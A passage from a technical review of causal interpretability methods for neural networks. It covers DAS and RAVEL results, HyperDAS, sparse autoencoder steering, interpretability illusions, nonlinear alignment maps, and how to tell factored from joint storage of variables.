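This is clearest for verbs. For the past tense of new verbs, DAS had a Cause score of 92.0% and an Iso score of 11.9%. With multi-task DAS, Cause was 1.2% and Iso was 88.4%, which means the penalty had in effect disabled the edit.

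The size of the subspace involves a similar trade-off. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. Larger subspaces generally gave higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores, as expected, because they carry more information about the source entity. Multi-task DAS could do well with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes the best Disentangle score came from 512 or 2,048. The layer can hold at most two mutually orthogonal subspaces of 2,048 dimensions, so good scores at that size are not evidence that the model stores a city's six attributes in orthogonal subspaces.

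Isolation also improved with depth. For "country", multi-task DAS already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually disentangles the attributes.

Another possibility is that early layers mainly record which city it is, and later layers look up the facts about it. An early swap would then tend to replace the whole city. Linear probes at layer 7 give this some support. They predicted every city attribute with 100% accuracy for cities they had trained on, even in new sentences. For new cities, accuracy was 96% for continent and 78% for country, but only 18% for latitude and 13% for longitude. A probe can learn the latitude of each familiar city by recognising the city, but this doesn't help with a new one. Part of the gap between continent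 and latitude may be because the data has 122 latitudes and only six continents.

### Attributes that change together

Some pairs of attributes were much harder to separate than others. Ordinary DAS changed the continent and timezone along with almost everything else. For instance, intervening on its continent subspace also changed the timezone 62% of the time. This is unsurprising because many timezone names begin with a continent or something close to it, as in "Asia/Shanghai" or "America/Chicago". Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects and could separate language from continent.

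All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. These methods were DAS and a method that selects individual neurons, multi-task versions of both, and a linear probe trained to find and remove an attribute. Average Iso scores make the problem look small. On new cities, the latitude subspace from multi-task DAS had an average Iso of 91.4%, but if all the errors were in longitude, swapping that subspace would have disrupted 43% of the longitude answers.

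The attributes in such a pair may have non-orthogonal or shared directions in this layer, so swapping one also changes part of the other.

Alternatively, later layers may compute one attribute from the other. The verb results look like an extreme case of this. A model that represents the verb "walk" can produce "walked", "walks", the pronunciation and the definition from it. It doesn't have to store the past tense separately at the earlier token, so there may be no past tense there to swap.

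Country and language could be related in a similar way. If the model infers that people in Paris speak French from the fact that Paris is in France, changing the country to Japan should change the language to Japanese. RAVEL counts this as interference, even though the edit changed only one stored variable and the rest of the model worked normally. Huang and colleagues compare such changes to the "ripple effects" researchers see when editing one fact in a language model also changes related facts.

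The high-level causal model behind RAVEL treats all the attributes as separate variables, although a country determines its continent. Under this model, a perfect edit that changed Paris's country to Japan would leave its continent as Europe. A low Iso score may therefore mean that the causal model lacks an arrow from one attribute to another.

Huang and colleagues found that editing the country changed the language and editing the language changed the country. The model could still be inferring language from country, even though an edit to the language should then leave the country unchanged. If the layer stores only the country, a search for a language subspace will find the country subspace, because swapping it also changes the language.

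Cities in the same country with different languages would make a better test. Montreal and Toronto are both in Canada, but most people speak French in Montreal and English in Toronto. If the model relied only on the country, a swap between them could not transfer the language, because the stored country is the same. A successful transfer would show that the layer also carries information more specific than the country.

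Interference between latitude and longitude is harder to explain by inference, since neither determines the other. They are among the least correlated of the city attributes that Huang and colleagues discuss, although both are numbers. The layer may store a single code for the city's location, or just its identity, and later layers may read both coordinates from that. Shared storage therefore seems more likely for this pair than for country and language.

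The failures might also come from the methods. All five swap linear subspaces (a group of neurons is a special case) at one fixed token. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one training objective, but they could still share a limitation.

### Letting another network choose the subspace

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction to one token by training a second network to choose where to make the swap and which subspace to use. The second network's inputs are a description, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on the base and source texts.

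The subject of the base question had to be hidden from the second network. Otherwise, the network could have learned to swap only when the question was about the target attribute, which would give perfect Cause and Iso scores without isolating that attribute.

For cities in Llama3-8B, multi-task DAS scored 55.8% on Cause and 77.9% on Iso, while HyperDAS scored 70.8% and 93.9%. The Disentangle score, averaged over the five kinds of entity, rose from 76.0% with multi-task DAS to 84.7% with HyperDAS. HyperDAS still uses linear subspaces, so linearity alone cannot explain the lower scores of multi-task DAS.

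Some of the improvement may come from steering the model more flexibly. When a city's name had three tokens, HyperDAS usually took the information from the last token of the source name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that had to treat base and source the same way. It did well on cities but averaged 76.9% across all five kinds of entity, hardly better than multi-task DAS.

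They also looked at how the subspaces for different attributes compare, and found that HyperDAS learned very similar ones for latitude and longitude. This might seem to confirm that the model stores the two coordinates together. But HyperDAS makes every pair of subspaces overlap heavily. It starts from one 128-dimensional subspace with matrix R₀ and reflects it for each attribute:

R = HR₀, where H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

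The second network supplies the vector v. The reflection leaves every direction at right angles to v unchanged, and these directions make up at least 127 of the subspace's 128 dimensions. The subspaces for any two attributes come from different reflections, so they share at least 126 dimensions and have a mean squared cosine of at least 126/128, or about 0.98.

Because a joint fit guarantees orthogonal subspaces and HyperDAS guarantees nearly identical ones, neither result is evidence of how the language model stores the variables. HyperDAS still isolates the attributes fairly well, so the separation must come from the few directions that differ, from its choice of tokens, or from the way v changes with the inputs.

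Sun and colleagues measured the cosine between the vectors v and found that the vectors were similar for all city attributes, but more so within an attribute than between attributes. They see this as a sign that different attributes occupy different subspaces. The vectors differ, but the formula limits how much effect those differences can have. The similarity between latitude and longitude could also come partly from the descriptions that the second network takes as input.

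### Testing the limit of linear methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that includes three RAVEL attributes: continent, country and language. It reports a single IIA on a test in which the swap should change the answer in half the cases, so an edit that does nothing scores about 50%, as it does under the Disentangle score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition based on the benchmark. One team made two versions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. The first passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the second adds a small neural network.

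These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, at the best layer for each attribute:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

Country was the hardest attribute to isolate with ordinary DAS. The same was true in Gemma 2 2B, where country had an IIA of 67%, compared with 85% for continent and 70% for language. This fits the idea that the model infers some attributes from others, because a city's country largely determines the other two.

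Arad and colleagues say the method uses the extra neural network only in training. If the final swap is linear, the 15-point gain for country shows that DAS had missed a better linear subspace, and it isn't evidence that the model stores country in a nonlinear way. The simpler tanh version did just as well on these attributes, so the extra flexibility of a neural network made little difference.

Arad and colleagues also warn that a very flexible method can construct a variable that the model does not use. A higher IIA from such a method needs additional checks before it counts as evidence about how the model stores variables.

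*From Directions to Regions* (2026) studies the same three attributes with a different method, which divides activation space into regions and describes an activation by the centre of its region and its position relative to that centre. The method beat principal components and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL. Using only the centres, it scored 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country.

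The continent score is close to DAS's, so the continent the network assigns to a city seems to depend largely on which region the city's activation falls in. The language and country scores are lower than DAS's. If the main obstacle were that the attributes form clusters that a linear subspace cannot capture, this method should do better on language and country.

Better searches have clearly improved the scores since 2024, so some of the apparent entanglement in the first RAVEL results was due to the methods. It is less clear whether the newer searches have separated the difficult pairs of attributes, such as country and language. HyperDAS averages Iso over all the other attributes, and the competition combines successful and unwanted changes in a single number, so neither score measures how often an edit to the country still changes the language.

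### On which inputs a subspace works

An average can also hide differences between inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026) divides the inputs into groups within which swaps almost always succeed. It tests every pair of inputs in both directions and connects the two if both swaps give the predicted answer. It then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

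A small logic task shows how this can help. A GPT-2 model learned to compute

output = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true or false. DAS found a direction in an early position that seemed to carry the output, with an IIA of about 0.78. The method split the inputs into two buckets. In one, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the output was simply o₃. In the other, "o₁ and o₂" was true, so the output was always true.

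The direction carried only o₃. In the first bucket, o₃ and the output are the same, so swapping one has the same effect as swapping the other. The researchers concluded that they should split the output into two variables, o₃ and "o₁ and o₂". Repeating the procedure on "o₁ and o₂" revealed o₁ as a separate part.

The high IIA in the second bucket is less informative. Every input there has the same output, so a swap that did nothing would also give the predicted answer.

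This problem matters more in the paper's RAVEL experiment. The researchers used multi-task DAS to find a subspace for "language" in layer 14 of Llama-3.1 8B. To encourage the subspace to transfer the language, they sampled questions about language five times as often as those about the other attributes. Even so, the subspace's IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%.

Only about 10% of the pairs of cities compared were connected. The method found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted a city's bucket with 90% accuracy.

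The paper concludes that multi-task DAS isolated the language subspace by "collapsing the target representation". The subspace preserves some broad differences between languages but does not encode language in general.

The evidence for even these broad differences is weak, however. If both cities are English-speaking, the correct answer after a language swap is still English, so swapping an empty subspace would also pass the test. The 98% scores show only that the edit does little harm when the two cities share a language. Showing that it can transfer a language would require successful swaps between, say, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, and the paper reports that swaps between languages mostly fail.

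This remains unresolved even with the classifier, because the classifier uses features of the whole activation. It can classify cities as English-speaking even if the fitted subspace carries no information about language.

Huang and colleagues' detailed results for Llama2-7B follow the same pattern. On familiar cities with new templates, multi-task DAS raised the Iso score for language from 27.7% to 90.3% but lowered the Cause score from 54.0% to 20.0%. The Disentangle score improved from 41% to 55%, even though the edit now usually failed to change the language.

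### Effects that add up without being selective

RAVEL measures whether editing one variable changes others. Researchers can also make two edits at once and test whether they interfere with each other. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) showed that edits can do well on this second test and still change other variables.

The study generated sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Some training sets made positive sentiment and science occur together more often, to test whether this correlation would make the autoencoders' features mix the two concepts.

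The features looked well separated based on correlations alone. Most helped to predict only one concept, although a concept was usually spread over several features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature would mainly affect the concept it helped to predict.

To test this, they chose the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A linear probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If S_ij is the change in value j after steering the feature for value i, the two scores are

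selectivity(i) = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

independence(i) = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|

The sums exclude all values of the concept that i belongs to. Selectivity is high when a feature changes its own concept much more than it changes other concepts. Independence is high when a concept responds mainly to its own feature. A score of 1 means the intended change is as large as all the unintended changes combined, and a perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score.

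The table gives averages for training data in which sentiment and domain were weakly correlated (0.1). ReLU and Top-K autoencoders differ in how they keep most features inactive. Shift autoencoders train on differences between pairs of activations.

| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
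| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The ReLU features in Gemma had a selectivity of 0.25, meaning that the unintended changes added up to about four times the intended one. The most selective feature in the reported tests scored 1.29. Raising the correlation to 0.9 did not consistently worsen the scores, so the correlation in the autoencoders' training data was probably not the main cause of the low selectivity.

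These scores somewhat exaggerate the side effects. A shift from present to past tense changes the log-odds of both values, so the sum includes it twice but the intended change only once. Steering to five times the highest observed value is also a much stronger intervention than a swap, which copies values from a real input. Still, many of the unintended effects were large.

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. If their effects don't interact, the combined change should equal the sum of the separate changes:

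change from steering both = change from steering the first + change from steering the second

In tests on science and positive sentiment at five steering strengths, the predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly. R², which is 1 when predictions are exact, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder and both language models.

So the features had almost no interaction, but steering one still changed several concepts. Suppose steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of science by 1, while steering another raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering both raises positive sentiment by 2.5 and science by 4, the effects add exactly, even though each feature changes both concepts.

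Conversely, two features can be selective when steered separately but interact when steered together. For example, steering one might change only sentiment and steering the other only domain, yet steering both might double the effect on sentiment.

Mueller and colleagues call additive effects "disjointness" and describe the features as operating in disjoint subspaces. Additivity alone does not support that description. If an edit adds s · u + t · v, where u and v are the earlier directions 60° apart, the reading of a probe along u changes by s + 0.5t. The two effects add perfectly, even though half of the edit along v appears in the reading for u. They would also add at any other angle, so this test cannot show whether the directions are orthogonal.

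The choice of features might explain some of the poor selectivity. Other researchers had found that a feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features they chose for their effect on the probe. The intended changes were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower, and the effect of steering two features together was still almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

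## Whether the subspaces found are the only ones

An overlap score compares two estimated subspaces. It describes the network only if another reasonable search would have produced much the same pair. A layer of three numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose it stores two variables as

h = (a, a + b, b)

Suppose a layer's activation vector is (a, a + b, b). A researcher could read a along (1, 0, 0) and b along (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. But a is also the second number minus the third, and b is the second minus the first, so the researcher could instead use (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), which are 60° apart. Reading one variable with a direction from the first pair and the other with a direction from the second gives 45°. All four readouts are exact, so the researcher can't use accuracy to choose between the angles.

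However, the directions along which the layer writes the variables are unique. Raising a by 1 always adds (1, 1, 0), and raising b by 1 always adds (0, 1, 1). The difference matters when deleting a. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, a + b, b), which still determines a, whereas projecting out (1, 1, 0) leaves (−b/2, b/2, b), which depends only on b.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for checking a fitted subspace. They train linear probes on the part of the activation inside the subspace, and separate probes on what remains after deleting it:

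- Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy for the same concept outside it.
- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate for the second concept outside it.

Ideally, retention and purity are high, and leakage and interference are low. Unlike Cause and Iso, these measures are based on what a probe can read, so they don't show whether the network uses that information.

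The first experiment used short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspaces on one set of biographies, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. The table shows results, in percent, for two of their fitting methods. Logistic regression is a standard linear classifier, and its weight vectors span the subspace. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, is designed to remove everything a linear classifier could use.

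| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
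| Profession | Ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The ideal values come from probes on the whole activation and from always guessing the most common label. Retention can slightly exceed the ideal because probes with fewer inputs sometimes generalise better.

Logistic regression and LEACE each found a single direction from which a probe could read gender almost perfectly. But after the logistic regression direction was deleted, a new probe could still read gender with 98.7% accuracy. Deleting the LEACE direction instead reduced accuracy to 58.6%, close to guessing. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept can have several subspaces with high retention, and that the geometry of one may not hold for the others.

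The three-number layer suggests an explanation. LEACE is an oblique projection, so it reads one subspace and deletes another. It reads along the same directions as linear discriminant analysis, another method in the comparison, and deletes the same directions as a method based on the covariance between activations and labels. Accordingly, for gender, LEACE has the same retention as linear discriminant analysis and the same leakage as the covariance method. A probe can read gender along many directions, just as it can read a along several, but deleting the direction along which gender shifts the average activation removes most of what a probe can use. The overlap measured in the same network can therefore depend on whether reading or writing directions are compared.

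The result also depends on which subspace is tested. The two concepts look separate when the gender subspace is tested. A probe on it predicts profession no better than chance, and deleting the version found by LEACE raises the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. But deleting the LEACE subspace for profession raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A single direction can't distinguish 28 professions, and removing it has little effect, so testing the gender subspace was very likely to make the concepts look separate. The profession subspace is larger and can hold more information about gender, and some professions probably have mostly men or mostly women in the data. Principal angles would miss this asymmetry because they are the same in both directions.

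Measures of a subspace's purity also need a baseline. A probe predicted gender with 86.5% accuracy from the profession subspace found by logistic regression, compared with an average of 95.4% from random subspaces of the same size. Without that comparison, 86.5% would suggest heavy sharing. Across the five methods of fitting the profession subspace, the accuracy ranged from 73.4% to 99.2%, so a researcher could report either unusually little gender information or nearly all of it, depending on the method.

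### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

Earlier studies found nearly orthogonal subspaces for phones (the individual sounds of speech) and speakers in several speech models. Naowarat and colleagues examined one of these models, HuBERT. They fitted subspaces on recordings of 40 people and tested them on recordings of 40 others.

Probes on the LEACE subspace for phones identified phones with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the whole activation, and could barely tell speakers apart. The speaker subspace also held almost no phone information, but a probe on it identified speakers with only 48.9% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for the whole activation and 54.4% for the rest of the activation without that subspace. So the speaker subspace that is orthogonal to the phone subspace holds less speaker information than the rest of the layer does.

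The fitting method also mattered here. The earlier studies built their subspaces from the average activation for each phone or speaker. With that method, a probe identified phones from the speaker subspace with 61.3% accuracy, slightly more than the 57.7% from random directions. With LEACE, the probe's accuracy was only 11.7%.

The poor speaker scores came from testing on new people. When the researchers fitted the subspace on the same speakers that they used for the probes, leakage fell to 2.7%, which is chance level. Fitting a 40-dimensional subspace on 1,172 other speakers reduced leakage only to 39.7%. Using 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions reduced it to 6.9%, but a probe could then identify phones from the speaker subspace with about 70% accuracy. A subspace that large has an expected mean squared cosine of 0.65 with any smaller random subspace, so its angles provide little information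 about speakers in particular.

### Alignment in untrained networks

Swaps test what affects the output, so they rule out information that later layers ignore. But DAS searches through so many directions that some may control the output by accident. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random, untrained weights, which scored 50% on the hierarchical equality task.

In small random networks, DAS could not raise IIA, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wide random layer computes many arbitrary functions of its input, and DAS can find a combination that happens to move the output in the right way. Geiger and colleagues saw the result as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That is reassuring for their 16-unit and 32-unit networks, but in much wider layers, part of a high IIA could come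 from the number of directions DAS can search.

### Swaps through an inactive path

Even in a trained network, a swap can work along a direction that plays no part in the normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is zero for every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. The first unit differs between the inputs, and this swap converts part of that difference into a change in the second unit.

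Both directions have perfect IIA for the same variable, yet they are orthogonal. Two fits for that variable could therefore yield subspaces with zero overlap.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In a typical example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name Mary as the person who receives it. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little, but DAS still found a direction among its hidden neurons that affected the answer.

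The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A value above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average. The third column shows the result of repeating the swap after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the components reading it.

| Location | Along the DAS direction | Ignored part removed | Whole activation |
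|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The MLP converts 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect its output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. It also resembled a direction the researchers had calculated from the heads that read the signal, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This is still an angle of 39°, so two well-supported estimates of the same variable can have a squared cosine of only 0.61.

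### The reply

Some of the researchers who developed DAS object to calling this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides regard as a real path. Removing the part that the output ignores turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap using this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject the real path too.

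However, this calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, and a swap along a direction requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the real path passes the test. (The prediction in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would make the failure worse is incorrect.) The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because it leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, both directions fail, so the test can't distinguish them in the toy network either way. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

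Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as finding nothing, since their own search in the residual stream reached about 70%. A large percentage change in log-odds can also be trivial if the model was nearly undecided before the swap. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper by noting that several components usually share a signal, and that three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

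The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may just force one answer. In the experiment with names, by contrast, they tested on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Either kind of direction can be used to control the output, but there is more reason to worry when measuring overlap, because about 40% of the MLP direction's squared length lies in dimensions that the next matrix ignores. Its angle to another direction may therefore depend heavily on components that don't affect the output.

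### Many alignments for one network

Small networks allow an exhaustive search for alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They tested two algorithms for XOR, trying every possible group of neurons for the intermediate variables, and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

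They repeated the search in other small networks, covering every algorithm they could build from simple logic gates. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 in networks with two units per layer to about 3,700 in those with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. These searches considered only groups of neurons, so allowing rotated subspaces would add more candidates.

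Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of alignments, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, which may leave fewer alignments, but their layers are also much wider, which may allow more. Méloux and colleagues did not measure which effect is stronger in a large model.

### Activations outside the natural range

A swap combines parts of two activations, and the result may be an activation that no real input produces. Suppose the activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that some swaps must land outside the set of activations unless that set fills a box aligned with the swapped axes. The paper also found that, in practice,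 DAS, sparse autoencoders and edits that add the average difference between two classes shift activations away from those that real inputs produce.

Many of these shifts are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 3 makes no difference. A more worrying case is a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B activation makes the network output A, as intended. But that output depends on a hidden unit that stays at zero for every real example of either class, so the edit doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

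The researchers tried to prevent this by adding a term to the DAS loss that keeps each swapped activation close to the average of real activations with the intended values. In the earlier Alpaca experiment on price limits, a small weight on this term reduced the shift without lowering IIA.

On artificial data with ten classes, ordinary DAS reached an IIA of 0.997, and a search that used only the new term reached 0.999. Despite the similar scores, the rotation found by the second search shifted the activations much less and worked better on classes outside its training set. Smaller shifts reduce, but do not remove, the risk of using an inactive path.

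### Maps that bend the space

These problems all arise with linear subspaces, and they become much worse if the search can use any invertible function instead of a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a function can align any network perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it.

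These conditions make the result less surprising than it sounds. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough function can identify the input from its activation, compute the value of any variable, and output an activation that produces the required answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments confirmed the problem. On the same task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task with trained models too small to solve it. In the hierarchical equality task, the first layer had stood out as the easiest to align with rotations, but it did not stand out with nonlinear maps.

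As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may carry information that IIA does not. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A nonlinear map can also make overlap harder to measure. It places the variables in separate coordinates, but in the original layer those coordinates may correspond to curved surfaces, which have no single set of principal angles.

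### Controls for an overlap figure

Repeating a fit with different random seeds shows whether the search finds the same subspace each time. The overlap between refits of one variable is a baseline for judging the overlap between two variables. Sharma and colleagues' refusal subspaces in Llama did not pass this comparison. Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times on the same trained network. Retraining the network as well would show whether an angle between subspaces is typical of the task or specific to one set of weights.

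Running the search on an untrained network shows how much of its success comes from the power of the search alone. The comparison should use the same width and fitting method, since both affect how much IIA can arise by chance. Randomising a single component can also help. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

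Held-out inputs reveal overfitting only if they differ from the fitting data in the relevant way. New recordings of the speakers used for fitting would not have shown the weakness of HuBERT's speaker subspace, and a direction fitted to one pair of facts should be tested on other facts.

Testing the complement of a subspace reveals other copies of the variable, and a probe does this better than a swap. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, a probe on the complement of the illusory direction would find x in the third unit. Swapping everything except that direction leaves the output at 1, as if nothing else carried the variable.

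Comparing a subspace with random subspaces of the same size shows whether any group of directions would give the same result. This comparison is needed for probe accuracy as well as for angles. In a BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict professions, Naowarat and colleagues found that 28 random directions were enough to read the profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as from the whole activation.

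## Separate parts or stored combinations

The angle between two subspaces does not show whether the network stores the variables separately or stores their combination, even when refits and random baselines suggest the angle is reliable. That depends on how the activation changes when both variables change, which a researcher can measure by splitting the average activation into parts.

### Splitting the average activation

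Suppose that variable A has three values and variable B has four. For each of the twelve pairs of values, the researcher averages the activation over many inputs with that pair. The resulting vectors m_ij, where i is the value of A and j is the value of B, always split into four terms:

m_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij

- μ is the average of all twelve vectors.
- α_i is the part for A: the average of the four vectors with A = i, minus μ.
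- β_j is the part for B: the average of the three vectors with B = j, minus μ.
- γ_ij is the interaction, which is whatever the other terms leave over.

If every interaction term is zero, the activation is a constant plus one part for each variable, so storage is factored. Otherwise, storage is at least partly joint. Many layers probably fall between fully factored and fully joint storage, so it helps to know what share of the variance comes from the interaction terms.

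The three vectors α_i sum to zero, so they span at most two dimensions. For the same reason, the four β_j span at most three. The interaction terms sum to zero for each value of A and for each value of B, so they span at most 2 × 3 = 6 dimensions. Factored storage therefore needs at most 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions, while joint storage can use 5 + 6 = 11.

Statisticians know this split as two-way analysis of variance. Neuroscientists use it for neurons that respond to several things at once. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* presents a method that finds a few components of brain activity and relates them to stimuli, decisions or rewards. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* applies this method to recordings from a human brain, with terms for time, gesture, hand condition and their interactions. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers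 via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits transformer activations in the same way, using a token's position and the text in which it appears as the two variables.

If all pairs of values count equally, the variances of the part for a, the part for b and the interaction add up to the total variance, whatever the angles between the parts. In the earlier example with a on one axis, b on a second and their product ab on a third, each part accounts for a third of the variance if a and b are each +1 or −1. The network that stores a along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6) has no interaction, so its storage is perfectly factored even though its two directions are only 37 degrees apart.

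Whether storage is factored also depends less on the choice of coordinates than the angle between subspaces does. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix multiplies each of the four terms by that matrix, so an interaction of zero stays zero. If the interaction is not zero, its share of the variance can change.

Whether a network's storage is factored depends on the variables used to describe it. Doan and colleagues' models had to compare the polarity of an assumption with the polarity of a claim. If a network stored those two polarities on separate axes, its storage would be factored for that pair. But the assumption's polarity is the product of the claim's polarity and the relative polarity, when each is written as +1 or −1, so the same activations would contain an interaction between the claim's polarity and the relative polarity.

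The split also requires examples of every pair of values. If some pairs never occur, the researcher can't calculate their interaction terms without further assumptions. If a pair occurs only a few times, random variation in its average will look like interaction.

### One unit for each combination

A layer could have twelve units, one for each pair of values of A and B, with each unit equal to 1 when its pair occurs and 0 otherwise. This layer stores only combinations of values, yet the subspaces for A and B are exactly orthogonal.

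To check this, take the average of the four vectors with A = i. It is 1/4 on the four units for that value of A and 0 elsewhere. The overall average μ is 1/12 on every unit. Subtracting it gives

- α_i = 1/6 on the four units with A = i, and −1/12 on the other eight
- β_j = 1/4 on the three units with B = j, and −1/12 on the other nine

In the dot product of α_i and β_j, the unit for the pair (i, j) contributes 1/24. The three other units with A = i together contribute −1/24, as do the two other units with B = j, and the remaining six together contribute 1/24. The sum is zero for every i and j, so the subspaces for A and B are orthogonal.

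The total variance is 1 − 1/12 = 11/12. The part for A has a squared length of 1/6 and the part for B has a squared length of 1/4, which leaves 1/2 for the interaction. As shares of the total, these are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. More than half of the variance is in the interaction, which an overlap score of zero does not show.

The consequences appear when someone swaps the subspace for A. Let the base have A = 1 and B = 1, and take the value A = 2 from a source. The swap adds α₂ − α₁ to the base activation, with this result:

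| | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit for the old combination is still at 0.75, and the unit for the intended combination is only at 0.25. If later layers act on the largest unit, the swap doesn't change the network's output. On random pairs of base and source, the swap therefore gives the right answer only when the two share a value of A, so IIA is 1/3.

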